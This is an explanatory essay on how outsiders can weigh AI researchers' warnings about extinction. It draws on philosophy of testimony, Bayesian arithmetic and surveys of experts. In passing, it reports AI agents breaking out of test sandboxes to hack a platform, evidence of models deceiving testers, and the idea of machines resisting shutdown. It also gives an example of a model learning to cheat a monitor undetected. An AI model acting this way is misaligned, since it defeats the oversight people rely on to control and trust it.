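# Expert Concern about AI Risk as Evidence for the Public

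## Why the public has to rely on researchers' judgement

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence worry that it could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humanity. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures signed a statement asking the world to treat the risk of extinction as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war, according to AFP's *Doomsday tech*. The worry reached a far larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Very few of those people could check whether what he said was true.

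Members of the public have to decide how much weight to give the worries of informed people when they cannot inspect the grounds for those worries themselves. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with doctors and physicists in mind. To apply their answers to AI risk, it helps to know what the warnings claim and who is making them.

### What the warnings claim, and who makes them

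Extinction is the narrowest claim because it means that every human being dies. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance above 10% within the next decade. This is a strong claim, since a disaster that killed most people would not count, and Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* argues that killing everyone would not be easy. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who takes the danger seriously, told AFP that a future system might spread new pathogens or provoke a nuclear war by hacking into early warning systems. He added that these fears do not concern today's AI systems.

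Permanent disempowerment leaves people alive but no longer in charge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". This could happen without AI rebelling. People might release such systems on purpose, or AI might gain economic, cultural and governmental influence so gradually that nobody could say when control passed. Some surveys of researchers combine extinction and permanent disempowerment in one question, so readers can't tell which of the two a respondent had in mind.

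Catastrophes that humanity would survive are less extreme than these. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected expert ratings of 24 risks. Even assuming pragmatic countermeasures, the experts gave five of them a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes, including inequality and unemployment, which humanity would survive. Less extreme still are the everyday harms that AI already causes, such as fabricated information, faulty code, misleading medical advice, and discrimination against minorities. Outsiders can often check these for themselves. A patient can take a chatbot's advice to a pharmacist, and a journalist can test a hiring program for bias. The more extreme the outcome, the less outsiders can check for themselves and the more they have to rely on researchers' judgement.

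The figures measure different things, though public discussion tends to compare them as if they measured one. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate often called the godfather of AI, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which might mean any of the outcomes above except the mildest. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has now joined its board, expects a permanent loss of control *if* companies build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without better methods for making it do what humans intend, and thinks most people *could* then die. A headline could easily leave out the "if" and the "could", which would change the prediction. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whose post appears in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), said he had no probability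 for "literal extinction", though he thought humanity would need a good deal of luck.

Zeteo presented Wolfe and eight others as "AI experts", a label that covers people in quite different positions. Coxon worked on making AI systems more capable and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Hubinger is a safety researcher who studies how such systems might go wrong and how to prevent it. Academics such as Russell have no product to sell, but they may see little of what the companies have not released. An executive like Amodei sees all of it but has a company to finance. Professional forecasters, who seldom feature in these news stories, may know little about neural networks, but the best of them have a scored record of predicting many kinds of events. A warning or reassurance from one of these groups doesn't necessarily reflect the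 views of the others.

### Why taking someone's word can be rational

A listener who accepts a claim because someone else asserts it relies on testimony. Speakers can lie, make mistakes or express themselves badly, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls the vulnerability problem. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) starts from how little choice people have about trusting others. Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat is of a particular medical type, but he has no evidence of his own for either.

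Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe something because an expert does. Suppose A has carried out an inquiry and has good evidence that a proposition is true. B has not carried out the inquiry, lacks the training to do so, and cannot judge A's evidence or perhaps even understand it. B may still have good reasons to think that A has good reasons for believing the proposition. Hardwig holds that this is enough to make B's belief rational, because otherwise most of what anyone believes in a complex society would be irrational. If B insisted on working everything out alone, B's beliefs would be cruder and less reliable.

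Specialists also have to rely on other people's judgement for most of their own field. Hardwig describes a physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. AI researchers presumably depend on each other in much the same way, so an engineer who speeds up training may have to take a colleague's word about whether models deceive their testers.

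Hardwig acknowledges that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for the expert's claim, and that the case for the claim grows no stronger when the layperson hears that the expert believes it. The chain of trust has to end with somebody who holds the evidence. He also allows the layperson to refuse deference when the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is giving way to pressure from colleagues. If the experts are divided, he grants that the layperson has no method for choosing between them and must either suspend belief or decide on a non-rational basis.

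The conditions for trusting an expert mostly hold for doctors. They treat many patients, the results can be seen, and someone who doubts a cardiologist can ask other physicians about that cardiologist. AI has never caused human extinction, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. Hardwig's argument that experts err less than laypeople applies where sustained inquiry is an effective way of finding out the truth, and it is not clear that inquiry into AI risk has reached that point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds growing experimental evidence of deceptive capabilities in AI models, but judges the evidence insufficient to determine reliably whether and how present capabilities would scale to a loss of control.

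Experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI also vary widely, according to the same report, as described in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentage predictions of doom are "absolutely unscientific" and that the situation is still controllable. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites another critic, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who wanted full attention on the problems AI causes now and doubted the more futuristic predictions.

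Read strictly, Hardwig's advice for when experts disagree would have the public suspend belief. That advice fits yes-or-no questions better than questions about how likely something is. Hubinger gave a probability that AI will kill everyone, and an outsider can likewise raise or lower an estimate without settling on belief or disbelief. Because leaving AI development alone is also a policy, voters and governments will have to choose one while experts still disagree.

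### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Alvin Goldman thought that Hardwig had left the layperson too helpless. A novice who lacks the expert's reasons can still have reasons for thinking that one expert's are better than another's. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, names five places to look for them:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
2. agreement from other experts;
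3. appraisals by people who assess expertise, including formal credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Novices have the most trouble judging experts by their arguments, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only someone inside the field can tell whether they are true. A novice can still observe whether one side keeps answering objections while the other side leaves them unanswered. Goldman takes this as a fallible sign of greater expertise, and he warns that a polished speaker can give the same impression. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic, arguing that in disputes such as the one over climate change, well-prepared debaters will outshine genuine experts unless the experts are also skilled debaters. Likewise, people who watch two AI researchers argue about extinction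 on television mainly learn who is the better performer.

Counting how many experts agree can mislead the public, because Goldman shows that a second opinion can be worth nothing, even when it comes from someone as reliable as the first speaker. Suppose X believes that AI threatens extinction, and Y then says the same. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the threat is real than when it is not. A disciple who repeats whatever X says adds none. Neither does someone who follows X only 40% of the time, if that figure would be the same whether X was right or wrong. Y can add evidence by having a separate source of it, or by hearing X's reasons, looking for objections X never considered, and finding that they fail.

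Anna Wang, who has worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called the fear a common sentiment among her peers. They might share it because many of them examined the problem and reached the same answer, or because they picked up the view from each other. Levy points out that these are hard to tell apart because good science involves a great deal of dependence on other people's work. A biologist rightly relies on evolutionary theory without having tested it, and it takes knowledge of the field to say when such reliance has gone too far. Climate contrarians exploit this difficulty when they dismiss a sound consensus as groupthink. Disagreement has to be weighed with the same care. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the least concerned of the AI experts surveyed were also the least familiar with some of the concepts used in AI safety. They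 may be unworried because they haven't met the arguments, or they may never have studied the arguments because they saw no reason to worry.

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because the certifying body vouches that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts it considers basic. A doctorate in machine learning or a job at a leading company is good evidence that someone can train AI models, but no comparable body certifies people in judging whether a technology will end civilisation. Goldman also distinguishes experts in the strong sense, who know many truths about a field's main questions, from experts in the weak sense, who know the evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Many safety researchers are clearly experts on extinction risk in the weak sense, but the dispute is about whether they are experts in the strong sense.

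A novice can more easily find out about experts' interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may also prefer to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well. With AI, it is less clear which way financial interests would bias claims about risk. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to sell shares to the public, and sceptics say that frightening warnings make AI look powerful and worth investing in, but warnings that the product could kill them might equally put investors off. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, because the colleagues a novice might consult would share it too.

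Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. In his example, only an astronomer could say in 2000 whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. An astronomer whose predictions keep coming true has shown expertise to people who could never have done the calculation. This works only for predictions whose dates have passed. Outsiders can regularly score forecasts about what AI systems will be able to do in the next year, but a forecast of extinction can be checked only once, and someone who forecasts AI capabilities well may or may not be good at forecasting extinction.

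Levy concludes that people do use criteria like Goldman's, and use them sensibly, but only to extend trust they already have to new sources. People who start out trusting good sources are led to more of them, while people who start out trusting cranks find that the cranks have credentials, supporters and answers to every objection. This seems right about arguments and agreement, where applying the test takes some of the expertise the novice lacks. It is less convincing about financial interests and dated predictions, because a listener needs no training to find out who owns shares in an AI company or what a researcher predicted in 2023.

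### Medians and means

The public often hears expert opinion on AI risk as a single percentage that stands for a whole group. Someone who gives extinction a 10% probability expects it about as strongly as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. According to Axios, people inside a laboratory can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

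To turn many such answers into one figure, a survey usually reports the median or the mean. The median is the middle answer once all the answers stand in order. The mean is their sum divided by the number of people. Suppose nine researchers give these probabilities of extinction:

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 60%, 80%

The median is the fifth of the nine answers, 3%. The answers add up to 162, so the mean is 18%, six times as high. Nearly all of the difference comes from the two people who answered 60% and 80%. The mean of the other seven answers is about 3%. If the most worried researcher had answered 99% instead of 80%, the mean would rise to about 20% and the median would stay at 3%.

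The median of 3% and the mean of 18% are both correct, but they measure different things. The median is the middle answer, so it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried researchers are. The mean gives every answer equal weight, so it is the probability an outsider would reach by treating each of the nine researchers as equally likely to have the right number. From the same nine replies, one newspaper could report that researchers put the risk at 3% and another that they put it at 18%, although none of the nine said 18%.

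## How far expert worry should shift an outsider's estimate

Whether a newspaper prints 3% or 18%, its readers still have to decide how far to move their own estimates towards that figure. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, determines how far a given piece of evidence should move them from their starting estimate, but not what that starting estimate should be.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

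Odds compare how probable two rival hypotheses are. Someone who gives one hypothesis 20% and its only rival 80% holds odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. In odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival hypothesis is true. Evidence that is equally likely under both has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

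Take an outsider who thinks that the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI is either 10% or 0.1%. She gives 20% to the higher figure and 80% to the lower one. Her overall estimate is the average of the two, weighted by how much she believes each:

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 2.08%

She then learns that worry is widespread among AI researchers. She thinks there was an 80% chance of this if the true risk is 10%, and a 20% chance if it is 0.1%, since people sometimes worry about things that turn out to be harmless. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. Her odds go from 1 to 4 to 4 to 4, which is even, so she now gives each figure 50%:

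0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 5.05%

The news has more than doubled her estimate, but it is still below 10% because she initially thought the lower figure four times as likely as the higher one. A more sceptical outsider, who initially gave the higher figure a 1% chance, would go from 0.2% to about 0.5% on the same evidence. Neither could go above 10%, however many researchers worried, because neither thinks a higher risk possible. Real people consider more than two values, which makes the calculation longer but doesn't change the method.

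Disagreements about how much expert worry should count are mostly about the likelihood ratio. People who give the worry a lot of weight think researchers would seldom be this worried about a safe technology, while people who discount it think researchers would be nearly as worried whether or not the technology was safe, perhaps because they gain something by warning.

### What calm researchers would have meant

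Suppose the outsider had learned instead that AI researchers were calm. She had assumed a 20% chance of calm if the risk is 10% and an 80% chance if it is 0.1%, so the likelihood ratio is one quarter. Her odds that the risk is 10% rather than 0.1% would have fallen from 1:4 to 1:16, and her estimate of the risk from 2.08% to about 0.7%.

If she would have taken comfort from calm, she can't treat worry as meaningless. Before she hears anything, she expects worry with a probability of 32% (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) and calm with a probability of 68%. Her two possible later estimates, weighted by those chances, have to average out to the one she holds now:

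0.32 × 5.05% + 0.68 × 0.68% = 2.08%

If learning that experts are calm would lower an outsider's estimate, learning that they are worried must raise it. Otherwise she could predict which way she would change her mind, and she should have changed it already. The two shifts can differ in size. Here worry raises her estimate by about 3 percentage points, while calm would have lowered it by only 1.4, because she expected calm.

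Katja Grace, who has led several large surveys of AI researchers, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about it ending humanity. If that were true, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured. Her surveys found that it was false, so the public has lost that reason. Grace doubts that researchers' forecasts are very reliable, and she thinks the right response is to investigate the danger urgently and focus less on the exact numbers.

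A sceptic can accept Grace's logic and still give researchers' worry very little weight. In the table, the same outsider starts at 2.08%, but her opinion of how readily researchers worry varies.

| Her opinion of researchers | Chance of worry if the risk is 10% | Chance of worry if the risk is 0.1% | Her estimate if they worry | Her estimate if they are calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 80% | 20% | 5.05% | 0.7% |
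| They worry easily | 95% | 90% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| They are slow to worry | 50% | 5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |

If researchers worry easily, an outsider should expect them to be worried and would be surprised to find them calm. The outsider can therefore consistently say that calm would be very reassuring and that worry is only slightly alarming. But anyone who says this needs grounds for believing that researchers would have worried about almost any version of AI.

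Calm can be uninformative for the same kind of reason. In *Facing ai extinction* (2023), an AI researcher recalls knowing the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down, but assuming that colleagues had good reasons not to worry about it. After ten years in the field, the researcher concluded that the reasons were mainly cultural and historical. AI had been through several cycles of hype by 2012, and people who had seen them would probably have dismissed warnings about dangerous machines whether or not they were sound. If so, their calm had a likelihood ratio close to 1, while worry in such a field would have been strong evidence, as in the last row of the table. The field may no longer be slow to worry, since people may now go into AI because they fear it.

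Some people find worried engineers reassuring because an engineer who fears an accident will take more care to prevent one. This view is coherent, but it commits them to treating calm engineers as a reason for concern.

### Counting an opinion and deferring to it

The outsider in the example treated the researchers' worry as one piece of evidence and combined it with what she already thought. She could instead have deferred to them and adopted their opinion. If the researchers she trusts put the risk at 10%, deference would move her estimate from 2.08% to 10%.

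It is sometimes sensible for an outsider to adopt an expert's estimate outright. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) describes treating his local weather forecaster this way: if her probability of rain is 60%, so is his. If he has been secretly seeding the clouds, he should adopt the probability she would have if she knew. But he thinks complete deference is seldom reasonable outside idealised cases. If the forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy. And since nobody is certain of being able to pick good advisers, even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve total trust.

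The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gives deference a much larger role. According to her preemption thesis, as stated in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), someone who recognises an authority should adopt the authority's belief and let it replace all their own earlier reasons on the question. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, illustrates this with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority may still be in a hurry, but doesn't weigh that against the red light when deciding whether to stop.

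The main argument for preemption comes from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law. Suppose I know that an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do, and I give her opinion extra weight but still sometimes overrule it. I make mistakes at her rate when I follow her and at my own, higher rate when I overrule her, so I would do best never to overrule her. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats settle on green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green on about 75% of the trials, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time.

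Lackey thinks the rats' success proves less than it seems to. It shows that following a good source helps, but someone could do that by giving the source enough weight to always outweigh the other evidence, without setting that evidence aside. Following an authority except when her claims are highly doubtful is also a better policy than always following her. That policy requires the listener to keep using other evidence, because a claim can only look doubtful given something else the listener knows. Zagzebski allows that a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour may stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient could recognise the absurdity only by using the evidence that preemption had excluded.

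Lackey has two further objections to preemption that matter for AI. First, if two authorities contradict each other, the listener can't choose between them without weighing one against the other, which preemption rules out. Second, someone who has relied entirely on an authority and then loses faith in that authority has almost no other evidence to fall back on, having had no reason to collect any. Hexsel defends a narrower version of preemption against some of Lackey's criticisms. In this version, a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

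Zagzebski's view applies only if the layperson judges, as carefully as possible, that believing the authority is more likely to lead to the truth than working the question out alone. This is easy to judge for a weather forecaster, because anyone can compare the forecast with the next day's weather, but AI researchers have no such record on extinction. A layperson who did judge that the condition held would adopt the researchers' probability and set aside her own doubts. If she could not judge whether it held, she would have no authority to defer to and would have to weigh the evidence instead.

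Lackey thinks she should weigh it anyway, as jurors weigh a witness's testimony alongside everything else they have heard. On this model, experts owe their listeners more than a conclusion. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer only because a competent colleague has told her so, without any details of the tests. The diagnosis is right, and Matilda knows it is, but Lackey thinks she should not have asserted it flatly, because she couldn't have answered the patient's questions. An engineer who warns of extinction, or says there is nothing to fear, only because the safety team believes it may be in Matilda's position. A listener can find out by asking how the engineer knows.

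Judging experts partly by how well they explain themselves can mislead, since some people explain falsehoods well. Lackey says that a wholly unreliable speaker is not an expert, however well they present the case. But a layperson who can't measure reliability will tend to judge by clarity and patience instead, so Goldman's warning about polished speakers still applies.

### Why thousands of opinions may count as a handful

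So far the example has treated widespread worry as one piece of evidence. The public usually hears about it as a count: hundreds signed a statement, thousands answered a survey. Goldman's point that a follower's agreement can be worthless has an exact form in the same arithmetic. Suppose that one researcher, X, is worried, and that X's worry has a likelihood ratio of 4, which takes the outsider from 2.08% to 5.05%. She then learns that a second researcher, Y, is worried too. The ratio for Y's worry is

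(chance that Y worries, given that X does and the risk is 10%) ÷ (chance that Y worries, given that X does and the risk is 0.1%)

If Y is as reliable as X and reached the view independently, the ratio is 4 again, and her estimate rises to about 8%. If Y always listens to X but thinks critically, and agrees 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 1.5 and her estimate rises to about 6%. If Y goes along with X 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real, the ratio is 1 and her estimate stays at 5.05%.

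Goldman doubts that a novice can assume the experts are independent. Two experts who haven't influenced each other may still have learned from the same person. A small group of reliable people who think independently can therefore outweigh a large group who don't. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, he says, he would not be inclined to think a novice should believe the creationists.

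Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the general principle behind this. He argues that Goldman's formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours don't support the principle. He finds some truth in it, though, which he explains using what economists call information cascades, in which each person sees what earlier people decided and sensibly copies them. A long line of people who agree may therefore be relying on what the first two or three knew. Coady ends with a qualified defence of going by how many experts hold each view.

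One reason to side with Coady is that a follower may have chosen carefully whom to follow. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett discusses a case from Lackey's earlier work in which Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam, but only after checking that she is good at logic. It seems that Chad's answer should add something to Beth's. Barnett agrees that an onlooker learns something, but thinks it comes from Chad's favourable opinion of Beth. If Chad had vetted her and then missed the exam through illness, the onlooker would have just as much reason to trust Beth's answer. By the same reasoning, an engineer who adopts Hinton's opinion after looking into his record gives the public a reason to trust Hinton, but no new evidence about AI.

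Barnett also shows that opinions can be dependent even when nobody has copied anybody. In his example, millions of people tell a chicken's sex by its strut, and one woman, Dawn, tells it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. When a chicken walks by, Dawn thinks it is female and the millions think it is male. An onlooker should regard the two answers as equally likely, because the millions were bound to agree. Barnett's test for dependence is whether someone who knew one person's opinion could have predicted the other's.

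This applies to both camps in the dispute about AI. If a thousand researchers worry because each has worked through the same argument about machines that resist being shut down, a flaw in that argument would undermine the worry of all of them. The calm of a thousand others depends just as heavily on one premise if they all think today's methods will never produce human-level intelligence.

Most groups of experts fall somewhere between total dependence and total independence, and a formula from statistics covers the cases in between. Suppose that *n* people estimate the same quantity, that their errors all have the same variance σ² (a measure of spread), and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. The average of their estimates then has an error with variance

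(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The average of *m* fully independent estimates has an error with variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people whose average would be just as accurate:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

AI Impacts' 2023 survey received responses from 2,778 researchers. With a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives 2,778 / 556.4, so their opinions carry the weight of about five independent ones. The first hundred researchers alone would count as 4.8, and the other 2,678 add only about 0.2. The figure could never exceed 1/*r*, which is five here, however large the survey, because the error researchers share doesn't shrink when more of them reply. With a correlation of 0.05, the 2,778 would count as about 20, and with 0.5, as two.

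A correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, because the formula needs the correlation between researchers' *errors*, and nobody can calculate those errors without knowing the true risk. Nor can we infer that correlation from agreement alone, since reliable people agree simply by being right. Barnett points out that two people who are each right five times out of six will reach the same answer at least two thirds of the time. A survey of thousands still gives a much better picture of what researchers think than a survey of five, though it may not be much better evidence that they are right.

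Ignoring the dependence between researchers' opinions leads to absurd results. Suppose one researcher's worry is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. If 2,778 researchers were worried and all were independent, the combined ratio would be more than 300 digits long, and the outsider would have to be almost certain of the higher risk. Five independent worried researchers would give a combined ratio of 3.7, close to the 4 in the worked example.

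### When the most eminent experts disagree

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. They now disagree about whether AI could kill everyone.

In September 2026 an interviewer on the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton whether he would put the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10%. He replied that nobody knows how to estimate it but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and he mentioned cyberattacks and engineered viruses as ways it could happen (NDTV Profit, 2026). In November Bengio warned just as gravely, but without giving a number, that "we're racing towards huge dangers" (CBS News, 2026).

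LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also has no concerns about recent incidents such as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He said the agents did what people had asked of them and got out because OpenAI had designed the sandboxes (the sealed environments for testing them) badly. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports a deeper reason for his calm, which he gave in Paris two weeks before that interview appeared. He thinks large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence. His own company works on a different approach.

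Hinton puts the chance of extinction in the next ten years at 10% and LeCun puts it at almost nothing, so both would bet against it. They still disagree in the useful sense given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which covers any difference in how confident two people are of the same claim. When the claim is about extinction, the difference between 10% and almost nothing matters a great deal.

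The simplest approach is to average the three experts' estimates. LeCun and Bengio gave no percentages, so an outsider has to supply them. If she puts Bengio at 10%, like Hinton, and LeCun at 0.1%, the mean is 6.7%. It would still be 6.7% with LeCun at 0.001%, so the ordinary mean barely reflects how confident he is. She could instead multiply the three odds together and take the cube root, which gives 2.3% with LeCun at 0.1% and 0.5% with LeCun at 0.001%. The two methods differ by a factor of about three or more, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either here. Neither can produce an estimate higher than the most worried expert's, even if Hinton and Bengio have each found evidence of danger that the other hasn't seen.

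If the outsider sided with the majority, two against one for worry, she would adopt 10% and ignore LeCun's opinion. Under Bayes' rule, his calm cancels out one colleague's worry. Suppose that the three opinions are independent, and that each man's worry has a likelihood ratio of 4 and his calm a ratio of ¼. The combined ratio is 4 × 4 × ¼, or 4, and the outsider ends at 5.05%, the same estimate she would reach after hearing from one worried researcher. If Hinton and Bengio reached their view together and count as one, the combined ratio is 1 and she stays at 2.08%.

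The date of a statement also matters. Hinton has been warning about AI since he left Google in 2023, so anyone who took those warnings into account at the time has already counted him. He gave his 10% estimate in reply to a figure someone else had put to him, in an interview that followed Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply to it. Hubinger's estimate was above 10% within a decade. An outsider who treats the two estimates as independent is probably counting some of the same evidence twice. LeCun's calm was no more surprising than Hinton's worry. A change of mind by either man would be much stronger evidence than another interview repeating his view.

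Philosophers have studied a closely related problem called peer disagreement, in which two people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging a question come to opposite conclusions. Elga defends the equal weight view, on which each should think the other just as likely to be right. He imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won. If one of them gave himself a 70% chance of being right each time they disagreed, he would end up convinced that he was the better judge without checking a single result, which is absurd. Elga accepts that the same reasoning holds for larger numbers, so someone who disagrees with 99 peers should expect to be wrong, provided that the 99 made up their minds independently.

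Elga argues that the equal weight view, despite appearances, does not require people to give up their opinions on almost everything controversial. He thinks people who disagree about a large question seldom regard each other as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but they also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she has reason to expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too. LeCun and the people he criticises are in much the same position. They disagree about extinction, what the July incident showed, and whether language models can lead to human-like intelligence. Each side thinks the other is wrong about the related questions, so on Elga's view neither has to give way. LeCun's remark that Dario Amodei is "completely deluded" does not show that Amodei is wrong either. Elga thinks that finding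 a peer's answer insane is a reason to discount it only if such reactions have tended to be right in the past, and that it is no reason at all if the peer reacts in the same way and has been right as often.

An outsider has no part in the quarrel and no list of either side's mistakes. Elga's method would have her set aside the disputed arguments and ask which of the three she would have expected to be right. They won the same prize for the same work, so she may have no reason to favour any of them. If she has no opinion of her own and thinks they are independent, she again arrives at 6.7%. If she doubts beforehand that the prize indicates any skill in predicting catastrophes, she should give all three less weight and stay closer to her original 2.08%.

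Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, objects to giving peers' opinions equal weight. Suppose one peer has assessed the evidence correctly and the other has made a mistake. Splitting the difference would treat them alike, and it could make an unreasonable belief respectable merely because somebody holds it. On Kelly's total evidence view, what a person should believe depends on all their evidence, including both the original evidence and other people's opinions. Kelly and Elga agree, in passages that Barnett quotes, that additional opinions count for little unless they are independent.

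Kelly's view suits the experts better than the public. If Hinton has read the evidence correctly, he may keep his 10% estimate despite LeCun's confidence, and LeCun may likewise keep his own view if he has read it correctly. An outsider can't tell which of them has, so most of her total evidence is their opinions, and she ends up close to where Elga would put her. But she can assess some of the evidence herself. LeCun says the July incident was a failure of design and supervision, and she can read what investigators found and form a view on that. If he is right, she has less reason to treat the incident as a sign of AI slipping out of human control, but that wouldn't settle whether companies will build better sandboxes for more capable systems.

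## What building AI systems teaches about their dangers

An outsider who can't tell whether Hinton or LeCun has read the evidence correctly can still consider what their work qualifies them to judge. Both have spent decades working on neural networks, which clearly helps them predict what neural networks will do. But whether AI could end humanity also depends on governments, diseases, weapons and how hard it is to kill everyone, and people learn little about those by training models.

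### Four steps to extinction

Four things have to happen before an AI system escapes human control and kills everyone. Someone has to build a system capable of it, people have to lose control of that system, society has to fail to stop the damage, and the damage has to reach everybody. The probability of the whole is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of each later step, given that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose that a builder (a researcher or engineer who works on making AI more capable) gives the steps 80%, 30%, 50% and 20%:

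0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.4%

A colleague agrees about the first two steps but is gloomier about the others and gives them 90% and 80%:

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 17.3%

The colleague thinks extinction seven times as likely, although the two agree about everything their jobs are likely to have taught them.

Some routes to disaster skip a step. A terrorist who used AI to design a virus would not need anyone to lose control of the AI. The steps also overlap, since someone who knows how fast AI is improving has some idea of how much time governments would have to react. Still, people who build AI may have expertise on one step and none on another.

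Daniel Kahneman is known for studying professionals' mistakes, and Gary Klein for studying experts with good instincts, such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions, and some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. People who pick individual stocks or forecast politics many years ahead fail the first condition, however long they practise.

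Builders are most like the nurses on the first step. They train a model, test it, and soon find out whether it has improved, so some of them have probably developed a feel for what the next model will be able to do. They have had no such feedback on their predictions about AI in 2040. Kahneman and Klein observe that feedback on long-term judgements tends to be delayed, sparse and ambiguous, and that professionals who are good at short-term judgements can become overconfident about long-term ones.

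Builders get plenty of feedback about loss of control, but some of it may mislead them. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" from the psychologist Robin Hogarth for a setting in which people learn the wrong lesson. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. AI training could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose engineers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, and the monitor then catches less cheating. The engineers would see the same encouraging results whether the model had become more honest or better at cheating undetected.

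Builders have no practice with the last two steps. Predicting how governments would respond to an out-of-control AI system requires political forecasting, which Kahneman and Klein treat as close to impossible for anyone over the long term. Epidemiologists and agricultural scientists know more than engineers about what kills large numbers of people, but none has observed a disaster that killed everyone.

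Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal. For example, auditors can be skilled with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Professionals and the people watching them both have trouble telling where the skill ends, and confidence is a poor guide. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun puts it at effectively zero, and their certainty is not a reason to believe either of them.

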